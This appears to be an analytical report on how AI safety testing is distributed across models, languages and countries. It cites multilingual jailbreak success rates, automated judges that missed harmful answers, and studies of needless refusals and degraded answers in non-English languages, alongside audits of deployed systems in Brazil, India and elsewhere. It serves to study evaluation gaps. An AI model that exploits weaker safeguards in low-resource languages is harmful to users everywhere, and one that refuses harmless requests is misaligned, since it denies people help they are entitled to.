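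Expert testing is scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most advanced models have only a few hundred full-time employees in total. These organisations could not meet the demand if every leading developer asked for the most rigorous kind of audit.

Many useful tests don't require scarce experts. Academics and customers can run standard prompts on any public model, and Brundage and colleagues accept that such tests are easier to scale. Han and Takahashi tested 14 models on a set of 12,538 prompts. Scarcity is a reason to ration expert attention and access to confidential information, but a much weaker reason to leave a popular model without even an automated test.

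The shortage is also partly a political choice. According to an estimate in Just Security, $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust testing capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

Capability and danger are most closely linked for tasks that only the best models can do. Kimi K3 never took full control of its target in the browser tests, so a tester with only one week to study that danger should examine a leading American model. New capabilities are also the least understood, and what testers learn from the leading models can prepare them for weaker ones, which may soon catch up. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

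When many models can do a harmful task, safeguards can matter more than capability. Suppose a leading model always succeeds when it tries the task, and a weaker model succeeds a third of the time. If the weaker model complies with 94% of requests and the leading model with 8%, as in the DeepSeek comparison, an attacker gets about 31 successes per 100 requests from the weaker model and 8 from the leading one.

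Other risks have little to do with capability. A small model can leak personal data or insult an ethnic group, and a credit-scoring model with no language ability can wrongly reject applicants. Brundage and colleagues note that a specialised system may be dangerous in its own field despite poor general scores. Their definition of the frontier excludes such systems, although they say auditors could still consider them.

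Any single case of these harms is less grave than a pandemic or a crippled power grid. That justifies concentrating tests for catastrophic risks, but not other tests. It doesn't explain why half of all third-party evaluations of social impact should be about sensitive content.

A fault in a model with 100 million users can hurt more people than the same fault in a model with 10,000. Business use is concentrated in the models of three providers. Testing can be especially efficient when many products share one model, because fixing a fault in the model can protect the users of all those products.

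This advantage shrinks when the products run on modified copies. A test of the original Llama model would not have revealed the 14-point drop in the modified copy. Thousands of copies with a few hundred users each could together reach as many people as a well-known chatbot, but nobody publishes the figures needed to check.

More popular models do not reliably have better safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About a quarter had no safety-specific fields in their documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the documentation covered safety and governance, while who developed the model mattered a good deal. The researchers counted keywords, so a mention of biological weapons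 could count even if the page reported no test. People who choose a popular open model cannot assume that its developer has documented its risks.

Selecting models by capability can also give different results from selecting them by reach. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most capable open-weight models when CAISI tested it, but few people had downloaded it, so a tester selecting by reach would have chosen a different model.

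### What a first test is worth

Even if all three premises were always true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises concern how much harm a model could do, but a tester deciding what to do next needs to know how much harm one more test would prevent. That depends on what earlier tests have found.

Suppose each test of a model finds a tenth of its remaining faults, which the developer then fixes. After 49 tests, a flagship model has about 0.57% of its original faults left, and the fiftieth test finds a tenth of those. If an untested model started with as many faults, and they were equally serious, its first test would find about 175 times as many as the flagship's fiftieth. That first test would prevent more harm as long as the untested model had more than 1/175 of the flagship's users, or about 570,000 if the flagship had 100 million.

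The numbers are invented, and three of the assumptions may not hold. Developers keep changing their flagship models, so the fiftieth test may be the first of a new version. Some faults may also be more serious than others. If a flagship's remaining faults could help someone start an epidemic, looking for them may be worth more than a first test of a customer-service bot. Finally, a test prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI can correct ChatGPT for everyone within days, but the person who published a modified Llama model may have lost interest in it, and nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded.

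On the other hand, real tests often repeat one another, which makes the fiftieth test even less valuable than in the example. Reuel and colleagues found 134 third-party evaluations of sensitive content for Alibaba's models and seven of unequal performance across groups, which suggests that this happens. Another test of how Qwen handles hate speech would probably add less than an eighth test of whether it serves some groups worse than others. A tester can therefore do something close to a first test even on a flagship model.

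Brundage and colleagues report that they choose their projects partly by a system's expected risk and partly by how much they would learn. If evaluators applied that rule consistently, experts with confidential access would keep testing the most capable models for dangers that weaker models cannot yet pose. Cheaper tests would go to widely used models with few published results and to subjects that outsiders have neglected.

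Testing a sample of modified copies would be enough to start with. If researchers tested 300 of the 100,000 modified copies of Qwen, chosen at random, they could estimate the share that fail a given safety test to within about six percentage points. Choosing copies in proportion to their downloads would give more weight to the ones people use most. A sample of 300 would probably miss the few worst copies, but it would show whether copies usually pass a test that the original passed.

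## Which languages safety tests cover

A model can go through dozens of safety tests and still be almost untested in most of the languages its users speak. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with other languages, so English appears in about 90% of the datasets. One dataset covers 106 languages by machine translation, and the remaining 143 cover 31 languages in total.

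The catalogue may somewhat overstate the English share. The researchers started with datasets they knew, asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and then followed citations, so they could easily have missed a dataset described only in Portuguese or Japanese. But research papers show a similar pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a large and widening gap between English and other languages, including widely used ones.

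The gap is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 27 safety benchmarks, most of them multilingual, and found that only seven focused on low-resource languages. They also examined ten benchmarks for general ability, such as reading comprehension, and nine focused on these languages. Researchers evidently know how to build tests in low-resource languages but have built few for safety.

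*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 relevant studies. It found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions. The search terms named only Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so the review may have missed some work on other languages.

### A joint test in ten languages

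Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain measured the language gap in a joint exercise led by Singapore. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

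The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. A language model graded every response as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language then checked the grades and overrode any they disagreed with.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not identify which model had which rate. Rates in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Mandarin and Japanese also had lower rates, so the gap was not limited to low-resource languages.

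Safeguards varied widely by type of harm. They were strongest for intellectual property and weakest for jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. For privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

| Language | Automated and human grades differed | What the testers found |
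|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked 64% of the time on one model, against 26% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some answers were invented or incoherent |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Some answers gave a warning, then partial harmful instructions |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English answer was acceptable |
| French | 8.3% | Almost level with English overall, but 8–10 points worse on jailbreaking |
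| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points |

Cantonese, English and Malay also had differences of 5% or less, and Cantonese showed no clear disadvantage against English. However, the languages are not fully comparable, because the testers translated only part of the material into Cantonese and Farsi and left out the jailbreaking prompts, the category in which other languages did worst.

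The models also often replied in the wrong language. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of the outputs were in English. A safety score for Japanese may therefore measure the safety of English answers that many Japanese users could not read.

### How the automated grades compared with human ones

The headline disagreement rates combine errors of different importance. In 97% of cases, the French testers agreed with the automated judge on whether an answer was acceptable. They disagreed more often about whether the model had refused, which matters less if the answer was harmless.

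On one Japanese dataset of 400 prompts, people found 111 unacceptable responses from the two models combined, and the automated judge accepted 59 of them. It never rejected a response that people had accepted, so automated grading alone would have put the share of unacceptable responses at 6.5% instead of 13.9%. Across the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway.

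The Kenyan testers found that the judge accepted some unsafe Kiswahili answers and rejected some safe ones. A correction based on the Japanese results would therefore not suit Kiswahili.

The human grades also have weaknesses. One person graded all the Farsi answers, and the four reviewers of the Korean answers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds. According to the Japanese team, graders could also see which model had answered and the automated judge's grade, which may have drawn their grades closer to the judge's. Blind grading could have revealed larger differences.

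### What two older models can show

The exercise is older than the paper's 2026 date suggests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised it in February 2025, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute put the full report online that June. The exercise's percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of how often a leading model fails in Telugu or Korean at the end of 2026. The institutes also graded only one run per language, and they tested models without the extra filters that companies often add to commercial chatbots.

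Some findings hold even if the models are outdated. The French results show that an average gap of one point can hide a ten-point gap in one category, which could happen with any model. The Japanese grades show that an automated judge can halve the apparent rate of harm. A newer judge might do much better, but a tester would have to compare its grades with those of Japanese speakers to find out.

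### Why safety training transfers poorly

Models learn most of their languages in pre-training, from enormous amounts of text. Mustafa and Wu explain that safety training comes later and relies mostly on English examples. A model can therefore learn to write Swahili while seeing very few Swahili requests that it should refuse. English safety training helps only if the model treats a Swahili request much like its English equivalent, and a model that has read little Swahili has less basis for matching the two.

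*MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one. The researchers translated 100 safety questions and compared six languages. The preference for safe answers was much weaker in the lower-resource languages, and the strength of this preference partly predicted how often a model gave harmful answers.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested transfer more directly. They retrained two Llama 3.1 models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had already been removed, using either English alone or 12 European languages. They then gave each model 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

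| Languages tested | Smaller model, English training | Smaller model, 12-language training | Larger model, English training | Larger model, 12-language training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak, Slovenian | 3.3 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

After English training, the larger model was clearly weak in the second group and gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts. The smaller model did better in that group after English training than after training in all 12 languages. The paper concludes that English training is not enough, but only the larger model's results support that conclusion. The 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples, which may partly explain why it helped the larger model. All 12 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so transfer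 to Telugu or Amharic could well be harder.

Fine-tuning a model to work in a new language can weaken its safeguards, as other fine-tuning can, according to research cited by Lemofouet and colleagues. A group that adapts an open-weight model for Hausa speakers could therefore make it less safe while making it more useful to them.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Most tests look for harmful answers. Lemofouet and colleagues describe how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Some failures are less obvious. One prompt in the joint exercise asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The automated judge accepted both the English answer, which advised avoiding the neighbour and contacting the authorities, and the Farsi answer, which suggested talking to the neighbour.

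Many benchmarks would miss this kind of mistake because they check only whether a model refuses. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises them for overlooking conversations in which the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption.

The opposite failure is to refuse a harmless request or answer it badly. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied this failure in four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They gave each model, and a copy with its refusal mechanism disabled, harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. An automated judge chose the more helpful of the two answers.

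They define a language's "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the unprotected copy wins, and its extra cost as that share minus the share for English. In an invented example, if the unprotected copy won 40% of comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, Korean's extra cost would be 15 points. A model's weaker Korean should not distort this result much, because both versions share that weakness.

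In most cases, safety protections reduced helpfulness more for users writing in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai than for those writing in English. For the requests that sounded most dangerous, refusals explained most of the difference. For milder requests, the protected models rarely refused more often than their unprotected copies, but their answers were less complete and less practical. Users who received these answers would have no reason to suspect that a fuller one was possible.

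In most of the non-English results, the models gave users less protection from harmful answers and less help with harmless questions than in English. The study used GPT-4o to translate and GPT-5-mini to grade, so errors by either could affect the size of the measured gap.

Separate filters can make needless refusals much more common. One type blocks statistically unusual text, on the theory that attacks tend to look strange. In an experiment described by Mustafa and Wu, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages, as many people do in everyday conversation.

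A test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused every request in Thai. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu examined systematically measured mistakes on harmless material. On one of the five, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to reject harmless requests.

### What local tests find

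Some harms are missing from English tests, so translating those tests more accurately would not add them. In Taiwan, a common scam begins with a message saying that an online shop has mistakenly set up instalment payments. The message tells the customer to cancel them at a cash machine. Cash machines cannot cancel instalments, and following the instructions sends money to the scammer. A Taiwanese reader would probably recognise the trick immediately.

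In *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a test for such cases, with 200 harmful messages in Taiwanese Mandarin and 200 harmless ones on similar subjects, such as a genuine delivery notice. They used it to test two filters that flag harmful messages: IBM's general-purpose Granite Guardian and their own Breeze Guard, which they trained on Taiwanese material. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

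| Type of message | General filter | Taiwanese filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Health misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Hatred of ethnic and social groups | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The general filter scored 0.87 on one English benchmark but only 0.18 on Taiwanese scams. It did much better on political abuse, perhaps because an insult such as "pigs" is recognisable without much local knowledge. A scam that imitates an ordinary customer-service message is harder to spot. A lack of local knowledge therefore weakens a filter much more for some harms than for others, even within one language.

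The comparison favours Breeze Guard because the same company, MediaTek, built the filter and the test around the same six categories. Each category also has only about 33 harmful messages, but a score of 0.18 is too low to be explained by a few unusual examples. The test covers filters, so it does not show whether a chatbot would recognise the scam if a customer asked about it.

Prompts written locally can still miss local harms. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, sorted into 11 categories drawn from the wider safety literature, including self-harm, violence and bad health advice. None covers election disinformation, such as the AI-generated videos from Kosovo in the AIID. The prompts are in standard Albanian and omit dialect and slang, in which people often express threats and insults. The researchers have not yet published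 results for any model.

Safety benchmarks often neglect informal language. Of the 27 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, 18 do not account for dialects or mixed languages. On an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

Better tests can be expensive. Building a collection of about 75,000 examples of hateful and other speech in 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions and outside funding. A project in 28 languages paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Translation is much cheaper and is reasonable for testing harms that are similar everywhere, such as encouragement of suicide. Money for local writers would be better spent on tests for scams, slurs and rumours, provided the writers also chose the categories.

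### Testing for the gravest risks

Tests of whether AI models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced hacking are especially concentrated in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes this gap and proposes ways to close it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

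For everyday harms, testers can reasonably begin with the most widely used languages. But someone who deliberately misuses a model can choose the language, so a weakness in a language with few speakers can endanger people everywhere, even if the average result across 20 languages is good. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests. For the other tests, it suggests full testing in priority languages, basic testing in a second group and a minimum standard for low-resource languages.

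Testing only in English can also underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The danger of an answer depends on how much it adds to what a person could otherwise find. If a web search in some language turns up very little, the same answer helps speakers of that language more than it helps English speakers. An answer that seems low-risk in one country could also be dangerous in another that barely controls access to biological materials.

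These tests are hard to organise. Graders need both native fluency and expert knowledge of weapons or hacking, and few people have both. The prompts can contain dangerous information, so testers cannot safely send them to an ordinary translation service. Export controls may also prevent testers from sharing them with foreign experts. Government institutes could provide secure facilities and recruit specialists in their own countries.

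The brief reports no test results of its own. It also says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters around it or both. A developer could test them separately to find out which to fix.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

It is unclear how many leading developers now publish safety results for individual languages. The May 2025 review by Yong and colleagues found that research publications often documented their languages poorly.

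In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English. It also advised testers to report results separately by language, dialect and type of harm, which suggests that developers, including the Forum's members, were not yet doing so routinely.

It is harder to tell whether the models' safety has become more consistent across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. The joint exercise found far smaller gaps, but it used different prompts, languages and definitions of failure, so the two results don't establish a trend.

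Comparisons within one study are more informative, but their results conflict. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested Meta's official Llama 3.1 models. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 18.5% of prompts in the lower-resource languages and 2.0% in the others. The larger model did so for 4.4% and 1.6%, which reduced the gap from over 16 percentage points to about 3. This suggests that more capable models may transfer safety training better across languages.

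In Alibaba's models, by contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that the newer model protected users less evenly across languages. Qwen2.5 protected users about equally well in every language tested, while the newer Qwen3 offered noticeably weaker protection in some languages other than English. The Qwen3 model was less than half the size of the Qwen2.5 one, which may partly explain the difference.

All of these models are older than the flagships of late 2026, and the question remains open for those newer models. A developer could answer it for its own products by running the same prompts in each language on its current and previous models and having native speakers grade the responses for both harmful answers and needless refusals.

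## Who audits deployed systems, and where

Auditors examine what happens after a hospital, a ministry or a search company deploys a model, which testing models in more languages would not show. Two recent counts show where auditors do this work. One covers academic audits of online platforms. The other covers audits of any deployed system in the Global South, which the researchers use to mean Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

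### Audits of search engines and social media

In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2025) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published by the end of 2024. In a typical audit, researchers send a search engine a list of queries, or set up accounts that imitate certain kinds of user, and record what the algorithm shows them. The table gives the most common choices, and one audit can count towards several entries.

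| Country | Audits | Language | Audits | Platform | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | English | 132 | Google Search | 67 |
| Germany | 24 | German | 15 | YouTube | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 | Bing | 16 |
| France | 8 | French | 7 | Twitter | 14 |
| Russia | 7 | Chinese, Italian, Spanish | 5 each | Facebook | 13 |

None of the audits focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. India appears in three or four of them (the review gives both figures), Nigeria in two and Kenya in one. English accounts for about 49% of web content but 75% of the audits, while Spanish accounts for 6% of web content and 3% of the audits. Only two audits covered Instagram, despite its popularity. The only audited platforms from outside the Western democracies were Baidu, Douyin and Alibaba from China and Yandex from Russia.

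Audit results from one country may not hold in another, even if the algorithm is identical, because the available content differs. A search engine that handles vaccine questions well in English may have far fewer reliable pages to rank in Amharic.

The harms that auditors look for also reflect American concerns. Of the 46 audits that compared groups of people, 38 considered gender and 17 considered race. Of the 17 that considered race, 11 covered only the United States. The review lists every group attribute the audits examined, and caste is not among them.

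### Why access does not explain the pattern

Lack of access cannot explain why so many of the audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed chose the United States and English. They included only audits of platforms that ordinary people can use directly, and left out systems such as police face recognition because researchers usually need the police to cooperate. About half of the audits collected results without imitating a particular user, and a researcher in Delhi can do that on Google as easily as one in Boston, in Hindi or in English.

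Access is not perfectly equal. China blocks Google, and 32 of the audits relied on volunteers or paid participants, who are easier to recruit close to home. However, neither obstacle would prevent researchers from auditing YouTube in Hindi.

Where researchers work explains part of the pattern. Ninety-six of the papers had at least one author at an American institution, which is close to the number of audits that covered the United States. Elsewhere the match is poor. Researchers at Swiss institutions contributed to 15 papers, none of which focused on Switzerland, and nobody at a Russian institution contributed to any of the seven audits that included Russia. Some researchers evidently study countries other than their own, but seldom India or Nigeria.

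For their review, Urman and colleagues used English terms to search Scopus, a database of academic publications with some geographical bias. They also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin, and found no audits that collected data. They did not report searching in Hindi, Portuguese or Arabic. Researchers who test generative AI often use different vocabulary, so the review probably misses many of their tests.

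It also labels the countries in 44 of the audits only as "mixed". Even if all 44 included India, its total would be at most 48, less than half the American figure. Hindi may also be among the several unspecified languages used in 17 or 18 audits. These gaps could considerably change the figures for individual countries, but they are too small to reverse the overall pattern.

### Counting audits in the Global South

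Systems run by governments and hospitals are much harder to examine than search engines. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in the past decade. Smart's 2024 analysis covered 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted only audits of systems that were in use or close to it. They included second-party audits, usually commissioned by someone with a stake in the system, and third-party audits, which have no such tie. They excluded journalism, advocacy, maps of government policy and reports on how ready a country is for AI. They say the total is between ten and fifteen by the strictest definition.

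The total depends heavily on these rules. The paper treats only six published studies as audits, three in Latin America and three in India. GobLab, a laboratory at a Chilean university, has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments of public-sector models. Counting each of those separately, along with three looser studies that the paper mentions, would bring the total above twenty. The paper does not mention Derechos Digitales' *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), which assessed ten more government systems in Latin America with a shared method. It also does not list *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), an audit of commercial and open-source face recognition.

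Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have an interest in the result. Their employer, Eticas, has a commercial arm that sells audits, as the paper discloses, and Galdon Clavell is president of the auditors' professional association. A low count suggests that more audits are needed. However, the digital-rights group EFF (2024), which doesn't sell audits, also found that Latin American governments were deploying automated systems without adequate safeguards or oversight. Even a count of 40 would be low for regions that contain most of the world's people.

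In Latin America, the three published audits amount to about 1% of the documented algorithms. This is a rough guide, because the inventory is incomplete and may include systems no longer in use. Dividing one main figure by the other would not give a valid coverage rate, because one covers four regions and the other covers only one.

It is also unclear how much higher the rate is in richer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point to the 524 British firms that a government study found selling AI assurance, but that figure doesn't measure how many audits the firms carry out, and many audits stay private. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered had done so. The paper is good evidence that auditors examine very few systems in the Global South, but it does not measure the gap between South and North.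 The review of online platforms is better evidence of a gap because it uses the same counting method for every country.

### Two percentages with a different origin

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also write that 84% of platform audits used Western samples and that 65% of the audits' authors worked at Western institutions. They credit both figures to Urman and colleagues, who took them from an earlier study of a different body of research. That study, *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), analysed 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in AI. In 108 of them (84%), all the human participants came from Western countries.

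Many of those papers reused old datasets to test a method rather than auditing deployed systems. Of these, 23 used the Adult dataset of American incomes, 21 used American criminal-justice records and 13 used German credit records. The 84% therefore measures whose data fairness researchers study, which may differ from where auditors work.

The 65% figure seems to have changed meaning. Septiandri and colleagues wrote that the authors "represent 20 unique countries (65% Western)", which most naturally means that 13 of the 20 countries were Western. The share of *authors* at Western institutions could be much higher, because American universities alone may employ a large proportion of them.

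### How auditors get inside a system

The few audits that exist depended on a developer's cooperation or a published method. The developer of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, took part voluntarily, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned the audit. Researchers had no such cooperation when they examined a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, so they reconstructed it from its published method and found contaminated training data.

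Civil-society groups in Buenos Aires challenged the city's face recognition system in court. The law allowed the authorities to use it only to find people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations found that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match welfare records, but could not get access. It published its method and human-rights findings instead. So the systems that decide who gets welfare or medical attention do not offer the equal access that search engines do.

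Even when auditors gain access to a system, their findings may not be made public. Eticas completed three second-party audits in Latin America, but the bodies that commissioned them published only the audit of Robot Laura. The other two examined a child-welfare model and a service that matches job seekers with vacancies. Published audits may also be unrepresentative, because developers who volunteer for an audit may well have better systems than those who refuse.

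### A hospital system in Brazil

Robot Laura estimates a patient's risk from the last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, recorded over 24 hours. By 2021, it had handled more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank published the full audit of the system as *Robô Laura* (2021), and Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise its results.

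The developers had trained the system to predict death in hospital and set it to overpredict deaths so that it would miss fewer patients. It predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, while 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women actually died. Missed cases stayed at 5% to 6%.

The results were worse for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alarms about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. The system was also more likely to miss women of this age who were in danger. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these women but produce more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Fixing both problems would require a model that could better identify which young women were in danger. Eticas recommended warning hospital staff about the weakness and recalibrating the system.

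The analysis used 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital in southern Brazil. The developer also agrees on alarm thresholds with each hospital separately, so error rates at the other sites could be quite different.

### A child-welfare model with 3.9 million children

The unpublished child-welfare audit is the most detailed that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe. They must keep the country confidential, so nobody else can check their account. Eticas delivered the report to the institutions involved in March 2020.

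The model combines 280 variables from seven government sources, including the census, school records and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Local childhood offices in pilot areas get a monthly list of the children who score in the top 5%. The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family, although officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers tested five targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best.

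Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because there are too few places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases, so it misses the kinds of children the agency misses. It rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrant children lack a national identity number and barely appear in the records. A government that relied on the scores could mistake this lack of data for evidence that migrant children were safer.

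The developers had excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores than others. Scores also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell. Children with a relative who had had contact with the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. Some of that difference may reflect real danger, but it also means that a family's contact with the agency makes further contact more likely.

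The training data contained no 16- or 17-year-olds and no children whose parents' details were missing. The model scored both groups anyway.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

The developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for the child-welfare model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who will be separated from their family than to one who will not. A value of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Even a high value does not show how many of the children on a caseworker's list the model is right about, because that depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition or will experience the event.

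A simpler case shows the effect. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, so it is positive for 90% of people with a condition, and 90% specificity, so it is negative for 90% of people without the condition. The table shows the test's results for 1,000 people in two places.

| | 20% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 9 |
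| People without the condition | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 8% |

The test makes errors at the same rates in both places. In the second, however, there are so many people without the condition that a 10% error rate among them produces 11 false alarms for every correct one. In general:

**share of alarms that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

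A company could test its product honestly in a specialist hospital where 20% of patients have a disease, report that 69% of its alarms are correct, and sell it to village clinics where only 1% of patients have the disease. If the software and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct in the clinics. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the two places, which would make the hospital result an even less reliable guide.

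The child-welfare model predicts a much rarer event, since only about 3 in 1,000 children enter the separation programme. At the alert threshold, it identified 73% of those children. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would enter the programme. The model would flag 195,000 children, including about 8,500 of the 11,700. Only about 4% of its alerts would be correct, and it would miss over 3,000 children who entered the programme.

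The model could still help an office decide whom to contact first, because a flagged child would be about 15 times as likely as the average child to enter the programme. A false alarm may also lead to help that a family needs. The danger is that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" will treat an alert as near proof, or ignore a child who wasn't flagged.

The acceptable share of false alarms depends on how people respond to an alarm. A nurse who checks a patient unnecessarily loses a few minutes, but an unnecessary investigation can traumatise a family. To calculate the share, auditors need to know how common the event is where the system operates, which may be the hardest number to find in places with poor records.

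### Indian faces and voices

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count three Indian audits, all of commercial services that any customer can buy. They write that all three found that services that worked well on Western tests did much worse on Indian faces and voices, but the audits themselves give much weaker support for that claim.

Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, tested four services that detect faces and estimate gender and age. They used 32,184 official photographs of Indian election candidates (Parsheera and Jain, 2023). Every service misclassified women more often than men, and none could correctly classify people of a third gender. The Chinese service Face++ had the highest error rate for women, 14.68%, although it had done considerably better on women of other nationalities in earlier studies. Age estimates were off by more than ten years for between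 14.3% and 42.2% of the candidates.

A local developer's system does not necessarily work better for local people. The service from the Indian company FaceX failed to detect faces about as often as Microsoft's, which had the highest error rate at 3.17%.

The pattern largely disappears in *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021), which tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on several sets of photographs, including one of 142 people from New Delhi. On clear images, all three services identified gender correctly at least 90% of the time. Face++ scored 93% on the Indian photographs and 91% on photographs of Americans with parents from different ethnic groups.

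Results varied far more between services than between India and the United States. Face++ was 19 percentage points less accurate for Indian women than for Indian men, Amazon's service was about 4 points less accurate, and Microsoft's showed no gap. Face++ also did 21 points worse on Black American women than on the groups it served best. When the researchers degraded the photographs to look like newsprint, Amazon's service became 58 points less accurate for Indian men than for Indian women.

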